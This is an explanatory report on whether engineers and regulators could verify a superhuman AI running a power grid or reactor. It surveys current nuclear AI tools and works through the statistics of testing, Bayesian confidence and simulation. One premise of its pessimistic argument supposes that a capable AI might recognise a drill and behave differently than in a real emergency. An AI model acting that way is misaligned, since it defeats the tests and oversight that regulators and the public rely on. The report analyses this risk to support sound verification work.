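# Can human engineers and regulators verify a superhuman AI that controls safety-critical infrastructure?

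## The question, the terms and where AI stands in control rooms today

Power grids, nuclear reactors and air traffic control are safety-critical infrastructure, meaning that a failure can kill people or cut off a service a whole country depends on. The engineers who build such an installation must use tests, calculations, inspections and the operating record of similar equipment to convince a regulator that it is safe before it may run.

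These methods are harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Programmers write conventional control software rule by rule, and an inspector can read the rules. A modern AI controller gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system does well on recorded examples or in a simulator. Nobody can look at those numbers and reliably predict what the system will do in a given situation. Checking is harder still if the AI does the job better than the people checking it, and hardest for emergencies, which are rare and may be unlike anything on record. The question is therefore whether human engineers and regulators could ever have good grounds to trust an AI more capable than themselves with a grid or a reactor.

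### Verification, validation and related terms

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. For a grid controller, it might require that the frequency of the alternating current stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz, and that no line carries more than its rated current for longer than ten minutes. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification captures what is needed in the real world and that the system provides it.

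A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a controller keeps every line within its rated current, as the specification requires, but on a hot, still afternoon one line sags towards an untrimmed tree. The controller has met its specification, but the people who wrote it did not account for trees. In ordinary speech and much of the debate about AI, people use "verify" for both activities, which causes a good deal of confusion.

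Engineers measure how often equipment fails in two ways, depending on whether it runs continuously or only when needed. For equipment that runs continuously, they use the failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour or per year of operation. If the system that adjusts the output of a country's power stations makes a dangerous error twice a century on average, its failure rate is 0.02 per year. A reactor's emergency diesel generators, by contrast, stand idle until the plant loses its outside electricity supply. For equipment like this, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. A generator that fails to start one time in a hundred has a pfd of 0.01. An AI that runs a grid needs both measures because it operates continuously and must also respond to occasional emergencies.

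Any such figure holds only within an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the builders claim the system is safe. The builders of an air traffic tool might claim safety for up to sixty aircraft in a sector with working radar. If the radar fails, or diversions from a closed airport nearby push the number of aircraft above sixty, the claim no longer applies. The tool may still perform well in those conditions, but its builders have given no reason to expect that it will.

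An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a reactor's shutdown system, the main claim might be that the control rods stop the chain reaction within two seconds of a dangerous reading. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the sensors detect the dangerous reading and that the rods drop under their own weight if the power fails, each backed by test records and calculations. This structure lets a regulator who doubts the conclusion find the exact claim that lacks support.

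In this report, a superhuman AI is one that performs the control task better on average than the best human operators. It could still do worse in some situations. This matters a great deal for infrastructure because ordinary days make up nearly all of the average, so an AI could beat the best human team on every routine measure for twenty years and then handle one rare fault worse than a trainee would.

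Rare events can be divided into foreseen and novel emergencies. A foreseen emergency is of a kind that engineers have described and can simulate, even if it has never happened. For example, nuclear engineers have long calculated what would follow if a reactor's main coolant pipe broke clean through. A novel emergency is of a kind that nobody described beforehand, so no test was built for it. Examples of future novel emergencies are hard to give because describing one makes it foreseen. Engineers can at best look back at past accidents and ask which of them anyone would have predicted.

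### A grid controller as the running example

Suppose an AI ran a national transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines that carries electricity from power stations to local networks. No such system exists, but it would read measurements from every substation, order power stations to produce more or less, and switch lines in and out. When supply fell short, it would decide which districts lost power so that the rest could keep it. It would be superhuman in the sense just given because, in an average year, it would keep the supply steadier than the best human control team could.

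Severe emergencies, such as the sudden loss of several large power stations, happen once in 10 years. The wrong response to one can bring down the whole network. The AI must not turn such an emergency into a national blackout more than once in 10,000 years. Blackouts that would have happened under any controller do not count towards this limit, although it may be hard to tell afterwards which ones those were.

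### What AI does in reactors and grids now

Power grids have long used automatic controls, such as relays that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could. These devices follow rules that engineers wrote. Learned systems have entered control rooms much more slowly, and in American nuclear plants they deal mostly with documents.

IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that AI tools had been offered that year for nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States and accepted for most of them, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of the tools is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which helps staff find information in a plant's huge stock of documents. Atomic Canyon launched it in August after a pilot at plants run by Constellation Energy. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches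 virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute among the organisations that helped to develop it. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, spoke in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) of helping workers do more and never replacing them. A competitor, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 American partners for products that search old records and speed up filings to the federal government.

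Both companies' language models give their output to people and, in the words Slashdot quotes, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". An engineer would have to act on a wrong answer before it could affect a valve or a pump. This protects the plant as long as the engineer checks the answer, but the protection weakens if checking becomes a formality.

A forecasting tool called ThermalLimits.ai deals somewhat more directly with the reactor. It predicts how near the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, the caps on heat output that keep the fuel adequately cooled. The operators decide what to do with the reactor. Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave the tool's developers, Blue Wave AI Labs and the operating companies Constellation and Southern Nuclear, an innovation award for it in 2025.

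Hardware is another reason nobody has gone further. Most American reactors still have analogue controls, and their digital equipment is mainly sensors, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). A learned controller would have little to connect to. The exception is Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, which produces enough power to run about ten microwave ovens. The university built it in 1962 and converted it to fully digital controls in 2019.

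The American fission reactor that a learned model has come closest to controlling is PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor in Indiana. In July 2026, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) announced that researchers in Idaho, working with Purdue and the University of Illinois, had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically. In September, the trade press article *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) described the test as the first of its kind in the United States. The experiment linked computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia and the reactor. Instructions travelled over that link to an auxiliary control rod, which absorbs neutrons and so raises or lowers the power slightly as it moves.

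The experiment used AI only in its later stage. The team began with an ordinary digital control loop, which adjusts the reactor automatically and involves no learning. It then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Published accounts differ slightly on what this model did. Idaho National Laboratory describes it as running inside software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as doing the simulating. In both accounts, a learned model was part of the control loop, but neither states how much of the live rod movement it was responsible for.

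The team only had to smooth out small fluctuations in power and hold the reactor steady. Idaho National Laboratory did not report any emergency, real or staged, or give an error count. Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's computing and AI division, said the safety case "makes this real" and explained that the reactor's own safety controls could always override the model. The safety case therefore rested mainly on equipment that contained no AI. The test is good evidence that a learned model can be connected to a small reactor without displacing its protection, but it provides almost no evidence about whether engineers could do without that protection.

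The PUR-1 work relies on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical installation that continuously exchanges data with it in both directions. The twin is relevant to control because it sends data back to the plant. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a "digital shadow", which only receives data and is the usual arrangement where a nuclear facility isolates its computers against attack. The paper describes most nuclear work on digital twins as conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test environments, and presents its own system as groundwork for autonomous control. It also warns that models learned from data can generalise badly and get worse as operating conditions change, which is a problem for anyone who has to state an operating domain.

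Theos and colleagues require a nuclear digital twin to be more than 90 per cent accurate. Purdue University reports 99 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that predicts changes in a measure of how steadily PUR-1 produces power. Neither figure is a failure rate or a pfd. A forecast can be very accurate over a year of routine operation and still be badly wrong in the one hour when someone needs it.

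More ambitious controllers exist in simulation. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning controller that sets the power output and manages the pump maintenance of a planned type of reactor cooled by molten salt. It uses a surrogate model, a simplified stand-in for the full physics.

Fusion research has gone further with real hardware. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University tested an AI control framework called PACMAN in five experiments on a working fusion device. The hot gas in some of these machines can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second, too fast for an operator to approve each correction, so people stay in charge of the goals instead. The device is experimental and supplies no one with electricity, but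 it shows that some tasks are too fast for people, a practical reason for handing over control that has little to do with saving labour.

Several governments and companies have announced more ambitious plans. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a plan for an Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a China Daily report that describes a five-layer AI architecture, in which one layer is "physical-system control" and AI is used from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance. The report says China is also preparing an engineering verification platform for the system. Zaremba objects that large language models are black boxes and that nuclear safety demands transparency. The objection is fair, but it may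 not apply to ADANES, because the published list of layers doesn't specify whether a language model or a narrower learned system would be in control. ADANES is still a plan and has no operating record.

Microsoft has committed $60 million to a partnership with the US Department of Energy whose aims include automating reactor control at the national laboratories, according to Larson (2026) in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA are preparing PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. In December 2025, a Department of Energy scientist named Bahran gave a presentation at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium, which 404 Media covered in *Atoms for Algorithms*. One of his slides put human intervention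 in future AI-controlled plants at under five per cent "during normal operations". A critic quoted in the article called the claims on the slides "quite concerning". The estimate does not cover abnormal operations, where verification is hardest.

Electricity grids use learned systems in live operation mainly for forecasting. Britain's National Energy System Operator has used solar forecasts from a machine-learning model it developed with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit organisation. The model uses satellite images of cloud, among other data, to predict how much solar power will reach the network over the coming hours, which helps control engineers judge how much spare generation to keep ready. The forecast is only advice about one quantity, and the spare generation covers the error when it is wrong. The model does not start power stations, open circuit breakers or choose which districts lose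 power. The AI in the running example would do all of these things and also decide how much spare generation to keep. The grid work in POWER Magazine's list of the Department of Energy's AI challenges concerns planning, where there are months to find a mistake.

### The argument that nobody can verify such a system

Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, expects AI to spread in nuclear plants, but she told Communications of the ACM that she worries about over-reliance on models that people do not fully understand, and about a system "behaving in an unexpected way under an extraordinary situation". In the pessimistic argument, which has six premises, that worry becomes a claim about what anyone could know in advance.

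1. Claims of very high safety need more testing than anyone can do. The grid AI may cause a national blackout at most once in 10,000 years, and no trial can last that long.
2. Simulation covers only what somebody modelled. A computer can run through centuries of operation in a short time, but whatever the modellers left out will be missing from every one of those centuries.
3. Good results on modelled emergencies do not bound behaviour in novel ones. The AI may have handled every simulated storm and power station failure well and still respond disastrously to an event of another kind.
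4. Proof covers only what somebody specified. A mathematician may prove that the controller never overloads a line, and the proof will be silent about the tree underneath.
5. People cannot judge superhuman decisions. When the AI gives an order that looks wrong to the control engineers, they may be looking at a blunder or at a better solution than they could have found.
6. A capable system may behave differently under test. If the AI can tell a drill from a real emergency, its conduct in the drill is poor evidence of what it will do in the emergency.

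The pessimist concludes that engineers and regulators cannot verify a superhuman AI that controls safety-critical infrastructure.

This is an argument by elimination. Its conclusion is that no confidence in a machine is possible, because each known way of gaining it has a limit. Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the list of methods is complete and the limits still hold when engineers combine the methods. Proof or human review might close a gap that simulation leaves.

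The premises also differ in how much they depend on AI. The limits on testing, simulation and proof apply to any complicated controller, including the hand-written software that already runs reactors and airliners. Only the premise about human judgement requires the system to be superhuman. The premise about behaviour under test requires a system that can recognise a test, which a simple learned model such as a solar forecaster cannot do. A reader could therefore reject the argument as applied to a narrow system that steadies a small reactor, but accept it for a general system that runs a country's grid.

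A lot also depends on what "verify" means. In the strict sense, it means showing that the AI meets a stated specification. Under the premise about proof, this may succeed for some properties, but that success does not settle what will happen on the real network, which is a matter of validation. The pessimist's conclusion is strongest when "verify" means having good grounds to believe that the AI will meet the limit of one blackout in 10,000 years, including in novel emergencies. Even then, it does not follow that the AI is dangerous, since it could be the safest controller any grid has ever had without anyone being able to know that.

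The main reply is that engineers should verify the whole installation rather than the AI, because simpler equipment around the AI can check its orders and block the dangerous ones.

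## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

According to the first premise, nobody can test a system long enough to support a claim as strong as one blackout in 10,000 years. Whether that is true depends on how many tests the claim needs and how quickly engineers can run them.

### The zero-failure rule

An AI whose pfd is p has a chance of 1 − p of handling any single emergency. Its chance of handling n emergencies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the outcomes are independent, meaning that success in one doesn't change the chance of success in the next. An AI with a pfd of 0.01 would get through 100 emergencies without a failure about 37 per cent of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the pfd is any lower. It would get through 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. After 300 clean emergencies, either the pfd is below 0.01 or the engineers have seen a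 run of luck that had at most about a 5 per cent chance of happening.

A record of n tests without a failure supports the claim "the pfd is below p" at confidence level C when (1 − p)ⁿ is no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/p tests. For 99 per cent confidence, it takes about 4.6/p. Raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent therefore takes only about 50 per cent more tests, but making p ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

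Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" means a system worse than claimed would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the tests without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough. To work out that probability, an assessor also needs an estimate, from before the tests, of how likely the system was to be good enough.

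If a severe emergency occurs every 10 years and the limit is one blackout in 10,000 years, the grid AI may fail in one emergency out of 1,000, a pfd of 10⁻³. The rule then requires 2,995 emergencies without a failure, or about 3,000, and waiting for that many real ones would take 30,000 years. More frequent emergencies would not shorten the wait. If they came every year, the AI could fail in only one out of 10,000, and the engineers would need 30,000 emergencies, which would also take 30,000 years. A single failure during the trial would raise the requirement from 3,000 emergencies to about 4,700.

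### Test times for aircraft software

Aircraft software has to meet much harder targets. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in 1993. The paper calculates how long it would take to show by testing that a flight system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

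Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so a program with a fault fails at unpredictable times, whenever an input triggers the fault. The same reasoning applies to a trained model whose weights no longer change.

A system that just meets the flight target fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. With one unit on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years. Testing ten thousand units at once would cut this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. These times also understate the testing needed, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Under the zero-failure rule, reaching 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the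 target would take about three times as long.

Engineers might save testing time by using a reliability growth model. They test a program until it fails, fix the fault and resume testing, then fit a curve to the times between failures, which tend to get longer. They use the curve to predict how reliable the latest version is without testing that version separately.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the data of an earlier experiment. Over six successive versions of one program, the chance of failing on any given input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second needs that chance to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend had continued perfectly, the program would have reached this level after the team removed 23 faults. However, the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other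 five programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The method has diminishing returns because testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the system's average time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, the average had more than tripled, but total testing time had risen to 70 times the new average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Most growth models also assume that every fix works, but a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed.

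### When simulation makes the test feasible

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, which is that testing can become manageable when a system acts rarely and each test takes a fraction of a second. The expected test time is the time per test, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the failure probability allowed for that mission. With a tenth of a second per test and the same flight target, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input every hour needs 31.7 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days.

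They expected the exception to help few real-time systems. An engineer cannot choose how often a flight control system acts, and systems that act less often usually do more computing for each input. Someone must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

The grid AI fits the exception fairly well, at least for severe emergencies. An emergency might last several hours and involve thousands of decisions, but engineers can treat the whole sequence as one test of whether the AI causes a national blackout. If a computer takes an hour to simulate each emergency, 3,000 simulations take 125 days on one computer and 30 hours on a hundred. The first premise is therefore right about waiting for real emergencies, but too strong as a general claim about testing for this target.

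The calculation holds only if the simulated emergencies are independent and representative. They are representative if each kind of emergency occurs about as often in the tests as on the real grid, which depends on how engineers generate the simulations. If one real emergency in 500 is of a kind the simulator never produces, and the AI always fails in that kind, its pfd is at least 0.002, which is twice the limit. No number of simulations would reveal this.

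Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after twenty years and agreed that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. They warned that other doubts then become more important, especially about the test harness (the software that presents each simulated situation to the system and records its response) and the test oracle (whatever decides whether the response was right).

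Judging test results is difficult on the grid because the oracle must count only blackouts that the AI caused as failures. If it misses a random half of the AI's failures, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a pfd of only 0.002. Doubling the number of tests would make up for that, but it would not reveal a kind of failure that the oracle always misses.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers had credited them with one, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it, and what people already know about similar systems. A nuclear protection system might in principle be a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control uses huge networks of interacting software. The grid AI would be closer to air traffic control.

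Targets also vary widely. The same review gives 10⁻⁹ as the required pfd for the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion tests without a failure. If each test took an hour, a hundred machines would need more than 3,000 years to run them all. Simulation is feasible for the grid AI mainly because its target allows one failure in a thousand severe emergencies.

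### How much a clean record adds to what people already believed

The zero-failure rule leaves out anything engineers knew before testing. An assessor using Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises those probabilities as test results arrive.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined what an assessor could conclude from a failure-free record alone, starting from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. With that prior, a system that has run without failure for a period t₀ has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further period t. A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running for another ten, and a grid AI with 30 failure-free years has about a 0.3 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. The second figure is low because 30 years of good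 behaviour are weak evidence about the next 10,000, not because the formula shows that the AI is bad.

An assessor who starts with more knowledge can conclude more, but only if that knowledge is strong enough. Littlewood and Strigini considered a team that tests a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without one. With the kind of prior they used, the team had to believe before the test that the chance was already close to 50 per cent. In their main example it was 46 per cent, so the test added only four percentage points.

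They then looked for possible sources of such a strong belief. In mechanical engineering, a bridge that carries twice its intended load will almost certainly carry the intended load. Software and trained controllers lack this continuity, since they may fail on one particular combination of ordinary inputs and pass every harder-looking test around it.

The developer's past record is another possible source of evidence. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, there is still a one in ten chance that the next system falls short. The formula also assumes that the new system is much like the old ones. The first AI to run a national grid would have no comparable predecessors, so n would be zero.

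### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible pfd, even where there is no evidence. Statisticians often choose a convenient curve, and when the tests produce few or no failures, its shape can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem by requiring the assessor to specify only part of the prior. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for self-driving cars, which applies to the grid AI as follows.

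The assessor first states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better", where 10⁻⁴ was the developers' goal. The assessor does not spread the 90 per cent over values below 10⁻⁴ or the other 10 per cent over values above it.

Infinitely many priors agree with this statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³. For a record without failures, that prior puts all its probability on two values. It puts 90 per cent at 10⁻⁴, the worst value that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 10⁻³, where the claim is only just false and the AI therefore has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. If that 10 per cent were at a pfd of 0.5, a few successes would nearly rule it out.

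Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can justifiably have after n clean emergencies:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent at 830 emergencies. The number changes a good deal with the initial belief.

| Belief before testing that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better | Clean emergencies needed for 95 per cent confidence that it is below 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
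| 10 per cent | 5,710 |
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 90 per cent | 830 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. By the ordinary zero-failure calculation, showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

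Most of the saving comes from the assessor's initial belief, not the tests. In the grid example, successfully handling 830 emergencies raised the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high initial confidence could come from the history of similar systems and from simple safety equipment around the learned system, which engineers can check by conventional means. Without either, 90 per cent would be hard to defend for the grid AI. An assessor who starts with only this one belief can also never justify a pfd below 10⁻⁴, however many tests the AI passes.

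### When clean tests lower confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that if an assessor suspects the tests are not independent, a longer failure-free record can eventually reduce justified confidence.

Suppose an assessor is choosing between two explanations of a clean record. In the first, the AI has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row is 37 per cent, and its chance of passing 50,000 is below 1 per cent. In the second, the AI's pfd is slightly worse than the 10⁻³ limit, but every test has the same result, so its chance of passing them all is about 99.9 per cent, however many there are. A longer clean record therefore favours the second explanation more strongly.

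An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that the grid AI has met its 10⁻⁴ goal and give a 5 per cent probability to the tests being linked. Under Salako and Zhao's worst case, the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ never reaches 95 per cent. It peaks at about 93 per cent after roughly 2,200 failure-free emergencies, then falls to 87 per cent after 10,000 and to 11 per cent after 50,000.

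Tests might be linked for ordinary reasons. They might all be easy, the program that generates them might never produce the inputs that trigger the fault, or the oracle might be missing failures. They might also be linked if a simulator makes its 3,000 emergencies by varying 30 basic storms and equipment faults. If the AI's success depends almost entirely on which of the 30 it faces, the engineers have closer to 30 independent tests, which support a pfd of only about 0.1.

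Salako and Zhao found an exception for software that might contain no faults. A fault-free system passes any number of tests, so a long clean record never counts against it. This exception could apply to a very simple reactor protection system, but it fits learned software poorly. Salako and Zhao do not expect the machine learning in self-driving cars to be free of faults, and there is no reason to expect a learned grid controller to be either.

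A few failures among many successes can help support a safety claim, because they show that the tests do not all pass or fail together and that the oracle can recognise at least one kind of failure. Enough further successes can then raise confidence almost to certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number required. Engineers could get part of the same reassurance by testing a deliberately faulty controller and checking that the oracle catches it.

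### Building confidence during operation

If tests before deployment cannot establish whether a system is safe enough, operators could start with limited use and extend it as evidence comes in. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a policy of this kind. Before a car goes on the road, its developers show that its expected safety is acceptable. They also acknowledge that its actual safety might be worse and commit to reducing that uncertainty quickly through feedback from the road.

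Bishop and colleagues worked out a mathematical version called confidence bootstrapping, which Salako and Muhammad summarise in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). It uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. Operators keep exposure low at first, and the prediction for the next period improves as safe operation accumulates.

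The 50:50 rule shows that the method needs a good starting belief. Under Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, a year without failures gives 99 per cent confidence of only another 3.7 days without one. The operator would need 99 failure-free years to have the same confidence in another failure-free year.

A fleet of cars can collect experience quickly because thousands drive at once, but a country has only one transmission grid. In five years of cautious operation, the grid AI would gather a lot of evidence about ordinary days but would probably face no severe emergencies. Even if 30 countries used the same AI and their grids were similar enough to pool the results, they would see about three severe emergencies a year in total and take about 1,000 years to reach 3,000. Staged deployment can therefore catch an AI that handles routine work badly, but it provides very little evidence that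 the AI can be trusted in emergencies.

Once a system has failed, how much confidence in it is justified also depends on how detailed the failure records are. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by stepping in when it should not or by not stepping in when it should. A grid AI could similarly cut off a district needlessly or fail to cut one off in time. As long as the monitor made no errors, detailed and coarse records supported the same conclusion. After one error, an assessor who knew only that a failure had occurred could regain the lost confidence with enough further successes. But an assessor who knew which kind of error it was, and whose prior allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes that kind, could be left with no justified confidence, however long the monitor then ran without another error. Operators of a grid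 AI would therefore need to log what went wrong each time, because counting failures alone could make the system look safer than the evidence allows.

### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

Test results apply only to the version of the AI that was tested. Retraining may improve the AI in most situations and make it worse in a few. When developers change hand-written software, they can sometimes confine the change to one part and show that the rest is unaffected. This is much harder to show after retraining, which can alter numbers throughout a model.

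Zhao and colleagues calculated how much the test record of one version of a self-driving car can support a safety claim about the next. The first version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 per cent confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all 69 million miles count towards its safety claim. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the new version must itself drive about 19 million miles without a death. At 80 per cent, it must drive about 170 million, far more than the first version did.

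A new version can need more testing than its predecessor did, even if the predecessor was good. The assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the first version, but the case for the new one rests on a comparison that has a one in five chance of being wrong. By the same formula, a grid AI that has passed 830 emergencies needs to pass about 240 more if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the update did no harm, and about 2,190 more if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure.

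Salako and Muhammad report that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have since extended this work on changed software. Related results suggest that operation before a change can strengthen a claim when there is little data from after it, particularly if the assessor has some reason to believe the software has no faults. An assessor would have little reason to believe that about a retrained grid AI.

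Developers often change software because a test has failed. Fixing the fault and restarting the count from zero can be too lenient, because it discards the evidence that the developers let a fault through. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, follow earlier work by Littlewood and Wright in keeping the failure on record and assuming that the fix made no difference. They consider a claim of 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands without failure. With a standard prior that treats every probability of failure on demand as equally likely, the claim requires 4,602 test demands if none fail and 9,229 in total if one does. An assessor who commits to only a few of the probabilities in that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861 demands with no failures or 52,320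 with one.

An unchanged AI's record can also become less relevant if its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for a car that moves to a new city. A grid changes as new wind farms connect and old power stations close, so the AI's handling of emergencies 20 years ago may be poor evidence of how it will handle the next ones.

Simulation has a clear advantage here because engineers can retest every new version within days on an updated model of the grid. But they cannot keep using the same 3,000 emergencies. Once developers have adjusted the AI in response to its failures in those emergencies, it may do well in them without improving elsewhere, so passing them is no longer independent evidence. A team that retrained the AI every month and tested each version on 3,000 new emergencies would need 36,000 realistic ones a year.

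## Searching for rare failures in simulation

The second premise, that simulation covers only what somebody modelled, is true of the ingredients of an emergency but not of their combinations. A grid simulator that models ice storms, faulty relays and slow power stations can combine them into millions of emergencies that nobody has listed. The hard part is finding the few that the AI handles badly and working out how often they would happen.

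### Scenario libraries, digital twins and hardware rigs

A scenario library is a set of test situations that engineers draw from past accidents, operating records and expert judgement. They are common in work on self-driving cars because most driving is uneventful. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as trying a vehicle in representative and dangerous traffic situations instead of relying only on total mileage.

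*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in test scenarios. For the grid AI, a functional scenario might be an ice storm that brings down lines near a city. A logical scenario adds ranges and probabilities, such as two to eight lines lost over ten minutes to three hours. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, so one entry in the library can produce thousands of different tests. However, none of those tests will include the loss of nine lines if the engineers set the upper limit at eight.

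A digital twin, like the one Theos and colleagues built for the PUR-1 reactor, keeps the simulation up to date. Engineers could start a test from the grid's current state, including lines out for repair. They could also compare the twin's predictions with measurements every day, although nearly all of those measurements would come from ordinary conditions.

In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, engineers connect real control computers and relays to a simulator, which supplies the voltages and messages this equipment would receive on the grid. The rig can reveal delays, lost messages and equipment faults that a software model leaves out. Because the equipment runs at its normal speed, a three-hour emergency takes three hours to test, so engineers would run most tests in software and use the rig to confirm the important results.

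### How many runs plain random simulation needs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw emergencies at random, with each kind as common as in the real world, and count the failures. If k out of n independent runs fail, the estimate is k/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For a rare failure, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, getting the standard error down to 10 per cent of p requires about 100 failures.

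Observing 100 failures that each have a one-in-a-million chance per run would take about 10⁸ runs. At an hour per run, a hundred computers would need 114 years. If the grid AI failed in one of every 1,000 emergencies, which is exactly its limit, 100 failures would take about 100,000 runs, or about six weeks on the same computers. If it met its developers' goal of 10⁻⁴, collecting 100 failures would take about 14 months for each version. All three cases need far more than the 3,000 runs in "How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs", because measuring a probability takes more evidence than showing that it lies below a limit.

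*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) names importance sampling and splitting as two ways to reduce the number of simulation runs needed.

### Importance sampling

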